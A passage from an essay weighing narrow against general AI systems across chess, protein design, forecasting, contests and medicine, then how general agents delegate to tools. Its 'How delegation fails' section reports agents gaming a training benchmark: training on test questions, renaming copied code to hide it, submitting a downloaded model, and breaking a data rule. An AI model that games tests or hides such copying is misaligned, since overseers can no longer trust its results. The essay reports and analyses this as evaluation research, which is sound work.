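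Gemini loses to a chess engine, but its rating is still far above that of a typical Lichess player, which is about 1500, though below that of a typical master. So chess supports the objection's second premise, but it doesn't show that generality pushes a system below ordinary human level.

Much of general models' apparently large improvement at chess comes from using different rating scales. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated its strongest model, OpenAI's o3, at about 758, and less than a year later Gemini-3.1-Pro got 2201. But *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) entered o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is slightly older than 3.1, in the same tournament, and their ratings were only 316 points apart. Unless Gemini gained more than 1,000 points between versions 3 and 3.1, most of the gap between 758 and 2201 must come from how the two studies set up the games and calculated the ratings.

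*Game Arena* also tested the models at two-player poker, where the ranking was very different from the one for chess. GPT-5.2, which had come fourth at chess, won the most money, and the chess winner, Gemini 3 Pro, lost money. A high score on written tests may therefore poorly predict how well a general model plays any particular game.

### Can a language model become a chess specialist?

Queen has about 4 billion parameters, perhaps a thousandth as many as the largest general models. It combines a small general language model with a neural network from Leela, which processes the board position. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the language model to answer simple questions about the position the network had processed, such as which pieces could give check. They then had it analyse the positions that would follow the three most promising moves and combine those analyses into an explanation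 of the original position, and they trained it on that explanation. Seven rounds of this raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697.

Queen needed Leela's network. An early version that received the board as text instead of through the network lost all 32 of its games. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2987 for the network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead. Queen is therefore rated almost 300 points below the narrow system inside it. Queen's exact strength is uncertain, since *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a rival chess model, puts it at 2354 on another scale.

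Queen was built both to play chess and to explain it, and general models have an advantage at explaining. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade explanations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they used ideas such as pins and forks. Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, Gemini's 3.30 and Queen's 2.76. Sol may be biased toward its own explanations, but it also rated Gemini's higher than Queen's. People who want to learn chess may therefore do better with a general model that checks its moves with an engine, though an engine is still the better choice for winning.

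Leela's network is a transformer, the same broad type of neural network as a large language model, so transformers can play superb chess if developers train them for it. The general models are probably weak at chess because of their training, and perhaps a lack of commercial interest in the game, rather than a limit on what such networks can learn.

A general model can also write a chess engine instead of choosing the moves itself. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes engines that AI coding agents wrote in many programming languages. The best reached about 2100 on a scale where the top engines exceed 3500. Two of the engines beat Rustic, a solid engine written by a person, so the agents roughly matched a competent hobbyist. The experimenters stopped each session when progress levelled off and didn't ask for grandmaster strength.

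A more recent comparison uses StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each general model one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the best of these bots, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people. The contest was uneven because people had spent years improving their bots. The result shows that a leading model can't replace that work in an hour, but it doesn't show how well the model would do with a month.

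### Proteins and hurricanes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, researchers test prediction methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across.

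Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example, but the methods it outperformed were also narrow, so its success doesn't show that narrow systems are better than general ones. Ille and colleagues tested a general model, GPT-4, in *Generative artificial intelligence performs rudimentary structural biology modeling* (2024). GPT-4 could roughly position the atoms in single amino acids and in a short spiral chain, while AlphaFold routinely predicts the shapes of proteins with hundreds of amino acids.

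That test is old, and general models have since begun to design new proteins, but predicting a shape from scratch remains a job for narrow systems. Their advantage comes from data rather than money. AlphaFold 2 could learn from about 170,000 known protein structures, which laboratories had spent decades measuring and had put in a public database. DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, far less than a leading language model needs.

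AlphaFold's later history complicates the lesson that Goldfeder and colleagues draw from it. AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins, but AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson and colleagues found that it outperformed specialised programs at predicting how drugs attach to proteins and how proteins attach to DNA and RNA. AlphaFold 3 is still a narrow system, but it beat narrower ones, probably because the same physics governs all these molecules.

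Weather forecasting has followed a similar course. Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while newer systems learn from decades of past weather. Google DeepMind's hurricane model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

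Those official forecasts are a demanding comparison because forecasters can consult every available model, including DeepMind's. Neither comparison includes a language model, so they show that a narrow system can beat human experts, but not that it can beat a general one. A language model could read forecasts and write a public warning, but nothing in ordinary text would let it calculate winds across the Atlantic from this morning's measurements.

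Training on broad data also helps in weather forecasting. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data, then adapted it to separate tasks. Bodnar and colleagues report in *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025) that Aurora beat existing operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones.

### Programming contests

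OpenAI has tested a specialist model against one of its own general models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky et al., 2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming. The team prepared it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest in which secondary school students attempt six very hard problems.

They also designed a strategy for o1-ioi by hand. Each problem in the contest has several parts worth separate marks. For each part, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. Other software ran these on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked them. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

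OpenAI's next model, o3, had no such strategy. El-Kishky and colleagues took about 1,000 answers from it for each problem and submitted the 50 on which it had done the most reasoning. They also compared the models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website with its own ratings:

| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not given |
| o1-ioi, with its strategy | 2214 | 213 |
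| o3, without a special strategy | 2724 | 396 |

The score of 213 put o1-ioi near the middle of the human contestants, while 396 was enough for a gold medal. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362, also enough for gold. So the specialist often had a good program among its thousands of attempts but failed to pick it out. The general model had learned to check its own work, sometimes by writing a simple, slow program that was easy to get right and comparing its output with that of a faster one.

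Specialising o1 with extra training and the hand-built strategy raised its Codeforces rating by more than 500 points. But o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1, so the comparison wasn't between equal amounts of training, and this additional general training helped more than the specialisation did. Sutton described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*, and here it appeared within a few months at a single company.

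General models soon passed the best human teams as well. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems under the contest's time limit, while the best university team solved 11. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the remaining one. OpenAI said it hadn't trained either model specifically for the contest.

### Mathematics

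In 2024 narrow systems led in competition mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so people had to translate the problems first. AlphaGeometry 2 solved one geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some others took up to three days, while human contestants have nine hours in total.

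A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, and finished within the human time limit. But the company Harmonic announced that its narrow system, Aristotle, had also solved five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean. The general models' clearest advantage was that they did not need the translation.

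Google's winning model was also partly specialized. Google had given it extra training in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. But it was still a version of a general model that could do unrelated tasks, such as writing a cover letter, which AlphaProof could not do.

In 2026 the contest moved on to research. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-open mathematical problems. On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere. OpenAI proved that it can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found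 the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

Researchers had also used narrow AI on this kind of problem. In 2025 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, Google DeepMind and others used neural networks built to solve fluid equations, and found new candidates for blow-up in equations simpler than Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up without any outside force.

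The dispute affects who deserves credit for the idea, but not which kind of system can produce such a proof. The agents still relied on a narrow program that only checks proofs. But finding a proof is a different job, and narrow systems had not solved a famous open problem on this scale.

### Medicine and finance

In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a leading medical AI, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether GPT-4 could do better without medical fine-tuning (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). Their method, Medprompt, finds similar practice questions and shows them to GPT-4 with worked answers that GPT-4 wrote earlier. It then gives GPT-4 the real question several times, shuffling the answer choices each time, and takes the most common answer.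 With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA.

That result came from models that are now obsolete, and Medprompt did use medical practice questions, although only as examples. A comparison from late 2025 is more relevant to the products doctors use. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants made for clinicians, on 1,000 items from MedQA and from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. GPT-5 scored highest, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat both clinical tools.

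More recently, OpenAI said in its forum announcement *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had the best result so far on HealthBench Pro. OpenAI created HealthBench, so its models may have an advantage. These tests also don't measure everything a doctor wants from a clinical tool. A hospital may prefer one that cites an approved source for each recommendation, even if it gets fewer exam questions right.

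In finance, a specialized model fell behind a general one almost as soon as it appeared. The data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. About half of BloombergGPT's training text was financial, much of it from archives Bloomberg built over 40 years. Li and colleagues compared published results for both models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On ConvFinQA, which tests multi-step arithmetic questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%.

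BloombergGPT did slightly better than GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial agreements, but a much simpler program, trained on labelled examples of that one task, beat both. The comparison showed that a large private archive of text isn't enough to guarantee that a specialised model beats a general one. It didn't test what specialisation can do on an equal budget, because GPT-4 had cost far more to train.

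### Specialists made from general models

Several of these specialized systems were general models with extra training. Med-PaLM 2 was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and o1-ioi was a version of o1. Even Queen contains a general language model, and it learned its style of explanation from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for about $650.

In language tasks, the narrow system is often an older general model with special training, and the general system it is compared with is a newer model without that training. This helps to explain why specialists in these tasks fall behind so quickly. Extra training improves a general model in one area, but a newer general model may bring a larger improvement in every area. The specialist's maker can then repeat the extra training on the newer model and may regain the lead, as Google did with its olympiad version of Gemini.

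A company that wants the best medical model will usually start from the best general model it can get, so specialist models in areas like medicine are not an alternative to general AI. AlphaFold, Stockfish and the hurricane model, by contrast, did not require anyone to build a general system first.

### Why some narrow systems stay ahead

One might expect narrow systems to last where the input isn't language, where a simulator or a large dataset supplies plenty of practice, and where the goal is exact. The contests above allow a rough test:

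| Task | Who is ahead | Is the input text or code? | Plenty of practice data? | Exact goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Narrow | No | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft | Narrow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protein shapes | Narrow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane paths | Narrow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programming contests | General | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olympiad mathematics | General | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medical questions | General | Yes | Yes | Partly |
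| Financial documents | General | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Only the column about text separates the two groups completely. Programming contests and mathematics both have exact goals and automatic checking. These features can help narrow systems, but they also made both fields ideal for training general models, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

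Text probably matters because what a model learns from it transfers to many tasks. A model trained on most of the internet has learned a great deal about programming, medicine and company accounts before any specialized training, and the developer of a narrow system has to match that. Very little of that text helps the general model predict how a particular protein folds or choose the best of 30 legal chess moves. On tasks like these, the narrow system starts with almost no disadvantage and can devote its whole capacity to the task.

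A task outside language favours a narrow system only if it stays the same long enough for someone to collect data and train on it. Chess has had the same rules for centuries, and the physics of proteins doesn't change. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also outside language, but they were secret, so no specialist could practise for them, and Astra nearly achieved a perfect score.

Eight contests are too few to establish a general rule, and the two groups differ in how much money AI companies expect to make from them. Companies have trained general models heavily in programming because customers pay for it, while few customers need a model that plays chess like a grandmaster. If a company trained a general model on billions of chess positions, the gap would probably shrink a lot. The best test of the explanation would be a commercially valuable task outside language, such as controlling a robot, where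 developers of general and narrow systems both have good reason to invest.

### Better, cheaper or faster

A narrow system can remain useful after it stops being the best, because it may still be cheaper or faster. People who say that narrow systems win don't always specify whether they mean better, cheaper or faster.

In chess, the narrow system has all three. A game against GPT-5.6-Sol often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15. The version of Stockfish that looks at 1,000 positions a move examines 60,000 in a 60-move game, which takes the old desktop about a twentieth of a second. If the computer draws 100 watts and electricity is 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the game costs about $0.0000002 in electricity. Sol costs more than 70 million times as much and plays over 500 points worse. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sol's price also covers hardware and OpenAI's other costs.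 But even if Stockfish's full cost were a thousand times its electricity bill, Sol would still cost 70,000 times as much.

Other narrow systems are cheaper than general ones but not better. Suppose a company wants to sort a million customer messages into ten categories, and each message takes 200 tokens to read and 5 to label. At Astra's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the job costs $2,250 if the model doesn't reason before it answers. A small model trained for the task could do it for a few dollars on one rented graphics processor. If it made only slightly more errors, most companies would choose it.

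Speed can matter more than quality. Meta's ESMFold predicts the shape of a short protein up to 60 times as fast as AlphaFold 2, but less accurately. Its developers used it to predict more than 600 million structures in about two weeks. In StarCraft, a bot has to issue commands many times a second, and a language model that takes several seconds to choose a command would act too late to save its army, so McPheeters has the models write their bots before the game begins.

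## How does a general agent use narrow systems?

A language model that plays chess badly can still win if it runs Stockfish and copies the moves. This is the usual reply to the objection's second premise. How much the agent gains from handing over a task depends on whether it picks a suitable system, gives it the right input and detects bad answers. The best evidence comes from protein design, where laboratories can test the results.

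### One delegated job, step by step

Biologists often need a *binder*, a small protein that sticks to one particular target protein, for example to stop a virus from attaching to a cell. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, had two of Anthropic's general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, design binders for 16 targets. Each model got the names of the targets, a budget for cloud computing and about 16,000 words of advice on running such a project. Nobody told it which part of a target to aim at or what the binder should look like. Over the next 24 or 48 hours the work went through six steps, which are much the same in most delegated jobs:

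1. **Split the task.** The agent had to research the target, choose a patch on its surface, generate shapes for a binder, find amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, predict which ones would bind, and pick 30 for the laboratory.
2. **Choose a system.** The advice named candidate programs for each stage and required the agent to try seven of the shape generators. Within those limits the agent decided what to use for each target. The tested designs came from 24 different combinations of shape and sequence programs.
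3. **Format the input.** A structure predictor can't act on a request in English. It needs amino acid sequences, and the agent had to decide which stretch of a large target to include. It also had to install every program from public code and confirm that it worked.
4. **Run it.** The programs ran on rented graphics processors. The agent had $10,000 to spend on a single target, or $50,000 when it worked on 14 at once.
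5. **Check the output.** The agent used structure predictors to score its candidates, after checking that the scores picked out proteins already known to bind the target. It also discarded candidates that duplicated one another or resembled known proteins.
6. **Combine the results.** The agent put its best candidates through further rounds of improvement, ranked them, and delivered the top 30 for each target with a record of its decisions.

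Two independent companies then made and tested the proteins. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. For the other 15 targets, 27% of the designs bound (354 of 1,320). Claude found at least one binder for 14 of these targets, though only just for two. In a recent open design competition for one of the targets, RBX1, 9 of 245 comparable entries bound. Of Claude's 90 designs for RBX1, 28 bound, or 23 by the competition's way of counting. The comparison wasn't controlled, and Claude's reading list included the competition's results.

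None of the narrow programs could have done the whole job. A shape generator, for example, can't read a paper about a protein or notice that the budget is running out. But Shanehsazzadeh did not test Claude without the programs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they added.

### An example with invented figures

A simple calculation shows how delegation can help. All its figures are invented. A job needs planning, a specialised prediction and an interpretation of that prediction, and it succeeds only if all three steps do. If success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the others, we can multiply the probabilities:

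| | Planning | Prediction | Interpretation | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Narrow system alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| General agent using the narrow system | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| The same, with 5% of calls set up wrongly | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The second premise is true in this example because the narrow system is three times as good at prediction, but the general agent can triple its own success rate by calling that system. The agent would do better by making the prediction itself only if it set up more than two-thirds of the calls incorrectly.

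A perfect predictor would raise the success rate only to 0.81, because the agent would still sometimes fail at planning and interpretation. Once an agent has good tools, its success is limited by these general skills.

Checking can also help. If the agent recognised every failed prediction and retried it once with the same chance of success, the prediction step would succeed 98% of the time and the whole job 79%. In practice, a tool that fails on a hard case will often fail again. For example, none of Claude's 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound to it, although they came from several programs and three separate runs.

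### When the general model does more of the work itself

The 0.3 in the example isn't fixed, because general models are getting better at specialised steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), says that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 bound (10.9%), with at least one success for every target.

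The report compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a narrow program that generates protein shapes. Claude, which used RFdiffusion among other programs, had reached an even higher 27% three months before OpenAI's result. These comparisons are rough because the targets and budgets differed, but they fit the idea that a general model does better when it leaves generating protein shapes to specialised programs.

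GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from antibodies that already worked. It rewrote the parts of six *nanobodies* (very small antibodies) that touch their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 new versions (66%) bound.

OpenAI also has a stronger model that it hasn't released. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins that contain specified structural features, 43.7% of that model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has tested the MotifBench designs, and there are several newer programs than the original RFdiffusion. But if the result holds up, a general agent will have less need to delegate this step, which will no longer be one of the better examples supporting the second premise.

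### Four ways to delegate

Running an existing program is only one way for an agent to delegate. It can also give parts of the job to copies of itself with different instructions, send them to a smaller model that somebody has trained for such work, or build a new narrow model. These arrangements offer different benefits:

| Arrangement | What the agent gains | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing narrow tool | A skill it lacks | A tool that somebody has built and made available |
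| Copies of the same model | More work done at once, and a second look at it | A job that splits into parts |
| Smaller trained model | Lower cost and more speed | Many similar, routine requests |
| New narrow model | A skill or a saving where no tool exists | Data, computing power and a reliable way to score results |

Only existing tools and newly built models bear directly on the second premise, because they can be better at a task than the agent is. Copies and smaller models mostly change how much work an agent can do and how much that work costs.

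### Copies with different instructions

Copies of a model can work in parallel, each concentrating on one part of the job, though they have no skill that the original lacks. About 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The time saved depends on how much of the job the copies can share. Suppose a job takes one agent 20 hours, and 4 of those hours can't be shared because everything else depends on them. Sixteen copies could finish in 4 + 16/16 = 5 hours, but adding another sixteen would save only another half hour.

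The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, combined this arrangement with narrow tools. It aimed to redesign nanobodies to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One language-model agent acted as the principal investigator and set the agenda. Others acted as an immunologist, a biologist and a machine-learning expert, and a critic looked for errors, according to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*.

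The agents built a pipeline from three programs. They started with four known nanobodies and used ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, to judge possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the mutated nanobodies would fit against the virus, and Rosetta, a molecular modelling program, refined the predictions. A weighted score was then used to select 92 designs for laboratory testing. A mutated form of one nanobody became able to bind to two recent variants, JN.1 and KP.3, and a mutated form of another became able to bind to JN.1.

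These designs succeeded less often than Claude's (two in 92, compared with 27%), but they had to bind to variants that had evolved to escape antibodies. The agents also had more help than Claude. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) notes that a human guided them. People messaged Claude during its project only to tell it to resume after a technical failure.

### Smaller models for routine work

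An agent that manages someone's email sends its language model many requests, most of them simple, such as finding the date of a meeting. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, criticises the custom of sending all of these to one large general model and argues that small models should handle most of them. It outlines how developers could convert an existing agent by recording its requests, grouping the ones that recur, and training a small model for each group. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models as the default, with large ones reserved for the hardest cases, such as combining information from very long documents.

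The saving can be large, but it depends on checking the small model's answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent makes 100 requests at $1 each, and that a small model could handle 90 of them for 5 cents each. The bill falls from $100 to $14.50. If the small model gets 4% of its requests wrong and the agent repeats those with the large model, the bill rises to about $18. If the agent doesn't notice the errors and the job needs every answer to be right, the chance of success is 0.96 to the power of 90, or less than 3%.

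A small model can also do the delegating. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to choose which tools and other models to call. The training rewarded it for good results, low cost and following the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37.1% to GPT-5's 35.1% and was 2.5 times as efficient.

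The lead is only two percentage points, and GPT-5 is no longer a top model. But the result suggests that the component that coordinates the others can be quite small. That would make it cheaper to build the kind of combined system that Goldfeder and colleagues allowed as an exception to their case for specialised AI.

### Agents that train narrow models

When no suitable narrow system exists, an agent can try to make one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. Each agent was given a small language model that had only been pretrained, a test to train it for, and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agents could search the web, collect data and use any training method, but they got no starter code. The study used four small models and seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and *function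 calling*, which is turning a request into a correctly written command for another program.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) repeated the measurement in November with newer models and with a team of agents of its own. The scores below are percentages averaged over the four small models, and the overall figure gives some tests more weight than others:

| Who trained the small models | All seven tests | Function calling |
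|---|---|---|
| Nobody (pretraining only) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March | 23.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 |
| TrainExplorer's team of agents | 39.0 | 92.0 |
| The small models' own developers | 51.1 | 85.0 |

Developers' versions are still better overall, but the gap between them and the best agent shrank from 28 points to 12 in eight months. Some of the early gain was easy to get, because the untrained models often failed by giving answers in the wrong format. Just showing them a few worked examples raised their overall score to 18.1%.

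The agents' models beat the developers' own at function calling. In the most striking case from March, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had used far more computing power, but to train a general assistant that could chat, reason and write in many languages. Rank and colleagues point out that the agent had to produce only one skill. A narrow model therefore beat a general one of the same size, as the second premise predicts, and a general agent had built the narrow model in less than half a day.

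How people organise the agents also matters. *TrainExplorer* used the model GLM-5.2 in separate roles for proposing ideas, carrying them out and criticising the results. It also gave the agents a library of more than 300 research papers and made them change only one part of the training at a time. The same model in an ordinary coding harness scored 31.7%, about 7 points less than *TrainExplorer*. In trials on one of the small models, removing the planning based on the library lowered the score by 5 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by between 3 and 4. Dividing the work into roles was therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement.

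### How delegation fails

An agent may be unable to tell whether a narrow system's answer is right, especially when it delegates because it lacks the skill. Claude's rankings of its protein designs were useful, since 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 28% of all the designs it ranked. But Shanehsazzadeh found that the rankings did no better than the structure predictors' scores, on which Claude had mostly based them. Those scores were also of little use for predicting failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, typical scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for two successful ones. Laboratory tests were needed to find out that all the designs for MBP had failed.

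Agents can also lose track of their instructions. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses or drops older material during a long job. Rank and colleagues had forbidden the agents to use OpenAI's models to generate training data. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule and looked for other data. About seven hours in, after several failed attempts at training, it generated the data with an OpenAI model anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the agent. A sub-agent may lack instructions from the start, because it receives only what the agent above it passes on.

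Coordination also takes effort, and people supplied much of it in the protein project. About two-thirds of the 16,000 words of advice concerned tasks such as supervising sub-agents, pacing the budget and verifying results. Shanehsazzadeh rewrote those parts over a series of trial runs until Claude could reliably keep going for a day or two. Mythos Preview also did better when it worked on one target at a time. On the 13 targets that can be compared, 143 of 390 designs bound, against 104 of 390 when it handled all the targets together. Divided attention may be part of the reason, but each target also had 2.8 times the computing budget when it had its own run.

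For a new kind of task, such as the secret ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent may have no narrow system to call and no data for training one. It then has to rely mainly on its general abilities. Rank and colleagues' agents made by far their largest gains on function calling, where the right answer is exact and examples are plentiful. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 8% in creative writing and 5% in competition mathematics.

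The most worrying failure is a sub-agent that pursues the wrong objective. Rank and colleagues wanted models that were good at a skill, but they measured a test score, and some agents raised the score by cheating. A language model that checked the runs found 23 cases, across five agents, in which an agent trained a model on the test questions or close copies of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, had 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In one, it renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted a finished one from the internet instead.

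Some of these cases may have been honest mistakes, since the function-calling questions were online under the label "train". When Rank and colleagues caught such a run, they gave it the untrained model's score, but their checker may have missed others. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling questions, so its 89% may be too high.

An agent that delegates a training job could be fooled in the same way. It would receive a model that scored well but lacked the skill the agent had asked for, and would then use that faulty model in the rest of the job. Testing the model on fresh questions would expose this kind of cheating. Cheating is harder to guard against when nobody has a reliable test, as with a research plan or a legal strategy.

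### What the reply proves

These failures make delegation less reliable, but the objection still fails. An agent that uses a narrow system correctly 95% of the time can do the task almost as well as the narrow system does, and it can still do the task itself when that works better. The more tasks narrow systems win at, the more a general agent gains from being able to use them. The second premise therefore can't support the conclusion that nobody could build a machine that is superior across the board, unless "machine" excludes anything that runs other programs. An objector can fairly say that Stockfish deserves the credit for a game that an agent wins with its help, but that doesn't change the result of the game.

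However, the reply doesn't show that any particular agent has access to the tools. Claude could build binders because people gave it a funded cloud account, permission to access certain websites, and programs with suitable licences. Licence terms ruled out AlphaFold 3's trained model and several other well-known tools. Claude also couldn't have tested any proteins without the two companies that made them.

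Some of these barriers may be weaker than they look. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. Withholding a program may therefore not stop an agent from rebuilding it from a published description. Private data is harder to replace, because a description of a dataset doesn't contain the measurements.

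All the design programs in Claude's project were open-source, so people can use them too. The reply therefore also doesn't prove that only an agent would have the tools.

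## Can people with narrow tools keep pace with a general agent?

A biologist can download the same protein-design programs that Claude used. If people can run every narrow system that an agent can, any advantage the agent has must come from using those systems better or faster. In the open competition to design binders for RBX1, the entries succeeded much less often than Claude's designs, though that comparison wasn't controlled. A sceptic's argument would still hold if people lost some of these contests but stayed close enough that no agent got far ahead.

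### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case that nobody needs a general agent. He thinks of AI as a collection of *services*, systems that each do a bounded task with a bounded amount of time and computing power. Such a system can have broad knowledge and still do only a narrow task. His main example is a translation program, which might do better if it knew more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but would use all that knowledge to turn one text into another and then stop.

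People can combine services. Someone who wants a new aircraft wing might have one service turn the request into a specification, another propose shapes, another simulate the airflow and another look for faults, while an engineer chooses among the results. Some services would coordinate others, and some would build new services for tasks that no existing one could do. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services". In his talk *EA Global 2018 Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose here as "general" does in AGI. The system would produce agents but would not be built around them.

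Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research in the same way. Separate services would write code, run tests and suggest designs, so the research process would improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. He concludes that general agents would offer "no unique and substantial value", because people could get whatever they wanted from services instead.

He also doubts that competition would force people to give up control. In a market or on a battlefield, faster reactions may make it worth letting an AI system act by itself. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and depend less on speed, and people can evaluate an AI system's advice before they follow it, so they have little reason to hand those decisions over.

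This argument is about how superhuman ability will be organised. Drexler expects services to reach a superintelligent level and to bring many risks of their own, so he does not support the conclusion that a superhuman system is a confused idea. He later applied his services model to language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. A forum reply, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as writing that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

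### People who hold the best tools

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people usually compare a future AI with an unaided human, although humans will have better tools by then too. For example, an agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who could use an image generator.

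Grace doesn't claim that people with tools will beat agents. Her point is that if the gap is small, agents will gain power slowly, and societies will have more time and cheaper ways to respond, such as subsidising human involvement. She grants agents three advantages:

- **There may be no equivalent tool.** Training a system to be very capable might always produce an agent.
- **An agent knows the final goal at every step.** A tool that does one part of a job doesn't, so its choices may suit the whole job less well.
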